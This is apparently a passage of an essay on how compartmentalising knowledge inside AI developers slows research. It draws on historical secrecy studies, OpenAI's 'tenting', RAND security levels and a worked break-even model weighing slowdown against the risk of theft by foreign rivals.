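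The secrecy orders also changed what some firms worked on. Firms that received many of them were more likely to stop patenting in the affected field, and this lasted until at least 1960. The effect was concentrated among small firms and those without government contracts. But the orders do seem to have kept inventions secret. Gross tracked technical words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents and found that their use in books and other patents jumped only in 1945.

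Two other studies found that research fell when access to knowledge was restricted. Williams (2013) found that human genes sequenced first by the company Celera, which held them under restrictive terms for up to two years, attracted 20% to 30% less later research and product development than comparable genes. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) found that when the First World War cut scientists off from colleagues in enemy countries, those who had relied on foreign research published fewer papers in leading journals.

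None of these studies examined compartments within a single company, where a manager can see both sides of a boundary and overrule it. Compartments probably slow research less there. But a delay of even a few months matters more in AI research than in wartime chemistry, because AI methods go out of date quickly.

### OpenAI's tents

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had restricted access to its projects through a system called "tenting". According to SiliconANGLE's summary of the report, *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), only people cleared for a project could see its code and data. OpenAI had used the system in 2024 while developing o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. McKay adds in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* that only cleared staff could discuss the project in shared office spaces.

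SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI's restrictions made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. McKay writes that some staff found the restrictions almost impossible to work with. One person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing", but added that OpenAI had since started giving more people access to the parts they needed without showing them the rest.

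An all-or-nothing tent is bad for security as well as for research. Suppose a project has ten parts and a core team of 20, and another 40 people each need one part. If the company gives all 40 access to the whole project, 60 accounts can open everything. If it shuts them out, they can't do their work properly. If each part has its own access list and the 40 are spread evenly, 24 people can open each part and only the core team can open everything. The adjustment the source described should therefore have reduced the harm to research without giving up much protection.

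The evidence is thin, because all of these accounts go back to one newspaper report based on unnamed people, and none of them gives a number for the delay. OpenAI said the changes were part of a broader investment in security and not a response to a particular incident, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. OpenAI still showed o1 to the public in September 2024, ahead of its main rivals, though it might have done so sooner without the restrictions.

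The lead lasted about four months, until the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had trained models on answers from OpenAI's products, which a compartment around the research team could not prevent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give reasoning models as an example of an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer once a product is on sale. A compartment protects such an insight mainly until release, so a developer gets more protection for the same inconvenience by restricting methods that leave no visible trace in the product.

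### Engineers, computing power and tools

A company that moves engineers to security gives up whatever they would otherwise have built. For example, OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security in August 2026, according to one unnamed person cited by Reuters. Anthropic has reportedly moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. These figures are poor measures of how much compartments slow research, because the engineers also fix flaws, improve monitoring and keep services running. Production engineers mostly maintain live systems, so OpenAI's move probably slowed its product work more than its research at first.

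OpenAI said its new safeguards would add 20% on average to the computing needed for some aspects of training, and that the changes had taken substantial engineering work (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The safeguards include stricter isolation of test environments and more use of AI models to watch other models, so the 20% figure reflects monitoring and isolation, not compartments between researchers.

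A fixed overhead of this kind does less harm than its size suggests. If better algorithms halve the computing needed every eight months, they make up for a 20% increase in about two months (8 × log₂ 1.2 ≈ 2.1). Even if the increase applied to all training, the developer would fall only about two months behind its earlier schedule and stay there. Slow approvals and missed ideas, by contrast, can reduce progress every month, so the delay keeps growing.

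Restrictions on tools, such as ISL4's ban on other companies' cloud-based coding assistants, also slow research each month. *My picture of the present in AI*, an online essay, estimates that AI tools make engineers about 1.6 times as fast but raise the overall speed of AI progress only about 1.15 to 1.2 times. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the work and experiments also need computing power. On these estimates, a developer that gave up AI tools entirely would lose 13% to 17% of its overall speed. A leading developer would lose less than smaller companies that depend on other firms' models, because it can run its own models inside a restricted network.

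### Why RAND's experts disagreed

RAND's experts largely agreed that strict protection for insights would be expensive. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, they also generally accepted the need for strong security, but disagreed about whether the benefit was worth the cost at a particular organisation. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofed or electronically shielded rooms were necessary or good value, while most of those from intelligence agencies considered them essential against states.

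RAND describes the burden of each level without giving percentages. The burden is minimal at ISL1 and ISL2. Staff will begin to notice the constraints at ISL3, though defence contractors already work under similar ones. ISL4 and ISL5 amount to "a fundamentally different mode of operation". RAND leaves each developer to decide whether that is justified, which is reasonable, since the answer depends on the value of the developer's insights and who wants them. But a developer that wants to compare the options has to supply its own figures.

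Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out ISL5's ban on working in two top compartments as particularly hard for AI research, because researchers often need to combine insights from several areas. The best choice in one area can depend on a choice in another. Suppose the training team can use recipe A or B, the data team can use mix X or Y, and the four combinations score as follows:

| | Data mix X | Data mix Y |
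|---|---|---|
| Recipe A | 100 | 95 |
| Recipe B | 97 | 110 |

The company starts with A and X. The training team tries B, sees the score fall to 97 and goes back to A. The data team tries Y, sees the score fall to 95 and goes back to X. Each team makes the right decision on the evidence it has, but the company misses the best combination. Somebody who knew about both experiments might have tried B with Y. Requesting a summary, as Dr Chen does in RAND's example, helps only if one team suspects that the other has something relevant.

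A developer could deal with this by making the final assembly of a model its own compartment, whose members give up access to other top compartments when they join. Los Alamos worked much like this, combining results from the other Manhattan Project sites. Members of the assembly compartment would know the most valuable combination of facts in the company, so that compartment would need the strongest protection. Even then, a single spy among them, like Klaus Fuchs at Los Alamos, could take most of what they know.

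### The case that strict separation is workable

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because the competition is so close. His post is an insider's opinion about what companies prioritize, not an estimate of how much security slows them.

Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that the slowdown is worth accepting. If strict security made American developers 10% slower, they would still keep 90% of their progress as a national advantage, whereas with poor security they might keep none. He doesn't claim to have measured the 10%. He describes the problem as a tragedy of the commons, because a developer that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, while the country would gain if all of them accepted the same slowdown.

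He also thinks the strictest rules need to cover few people, because probably only dozens at a company need the key details of a given breakthrough, even if many more need the general idea. As evidence that private firms can keep compact secrets, he cites quantitative trading firms. People in that business told him that an hour's conversation could give a competitor enough to wipe out their firm's advantage, yet the firms keep their edge. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because a trading firm doesn't need to publish papers or explain its methods to customers, and foreign intelligence services are presumably less interested in it.

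One developer who spent about six years writing software on an isolated Israeli military network describes the work as annoying but feasible. He thinks AI researchers could learn to keep secrets, as his colleagues did, if they understood why it mattered. The inconvenience may grow, though, because a company has to install each outside AI tool separately inside such a network.

Both arguments favour starting early. A company that isolates its network before an emergency has time to solve practical problems, for instance by opening a secure office near where its employees live. If it waits until a government demands immediate action, it may have to ban remote work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also advise developers to start early on secure buildings and staff vetting, because these take years to set up.

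### A break-even calculation

Theft also reduces a developer's lead, so slower research can be worth accepting if compartments prevent enough theft. The calculation below uses invented figures to find how much slowdown is worth accepting.

Suppose a developer and a foreign rival both do research for two years. At its unrestricted speed, the developer makes 24 months of progress. The rival works at 60% of that speed and makes 14.4 months of progress on its own, so the developer pulls 9.6 months ahead. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance the rival has an intruder with lasting access to the developer's systems. If it does, stolen insights let the rival close 80% of the gap when the developer has no compartments, and 20% when it has them.

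Without compartments, the expected lead is 9.6 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8), or about 5.8 months. With compartments that don't slow research, it would be 9.6 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.2), or about 8.6 months. If compartments slow the developer by 10%, the developer makes only 21.6 months of progress and the gap before theft is 7.2 months. The expected lead is then about 6.5 months, so compartments are still worth having, but they add only about 0.7 months. The break-even slowdown is about 13%.

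In general, if the rival's speed is a share p of the developer's, the chance of lasting access is k, and theft closes a share a of the gap without compartments and b with them, the break-even slowdown is:

(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − ka)/(1 − kb))

| Chance that the rival has lasting access | Rival at 30% of the developer's speed | Rival at 60% | Rival at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | 5% | 2% |
| 50% | 23% | 13% | 5% |
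| 90% | 46% | 26% | 10% |

The developer should accept much less slowdown when the rival is close behind. In the first example, a 10% slowdown loses the developer 2.4 months of progress, a quarter of the 9.6-month gap. Aschenbrenner overlooks this when he compares keeping 90% with keeping nothing, because a developer that keeps 90% of its speed can lose much more than 10% of its lead. His conclusion holds in this model if theft is likely and the rival is well behind.

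The result also depends on how well the compartments work. If the rival could still close 60% of the gap by theft, the break-even slowdown in the first example would fall from 13% to about 6%. Poorly enforced compartments can therefore leave a developer worse off than having none, because they slow its research and it still loses most of the insights.

Compartments are easier to justify when the developer already has a lead. If it starts six months ahead, theft puts that lead at risk too, while the slowdown affects only new progress, so the break-even slowdown rises from 13% to about 22%. But the calculation counts only the developer's lead over one rival. Better models also earn the company money whether or not a rival is close behind, so the calculation understates the cost of any slowdown.

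For a competitor that isn't stealing, k is zero and so is the break-even slowdown. A developer that worries mainly about domestic rivals therefore loses ground by slowing down at all, which fits DePue's account of what AI leaders put first. Aschenbrenner is thinking instead of a foreign state with intruders inside several American companies at once. A government requirement that applied to all the companies would remove much of the disadvantage against domestic rivals, because none would fall behind the others by complying.

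A developer can also keep the overall slowdown small by restricting only some of its researchers. If strict rules slowed the researchers they covered by 30% but covered only a sixth of the research staff, the company would be about 5% slower, assuming everyone contributes equally. That is at or below the break-even figure in eight of the table's nine cases. The comparison assumes that the restricted group holds most of what a thief would want and that the rest of the company can work without its secrets.
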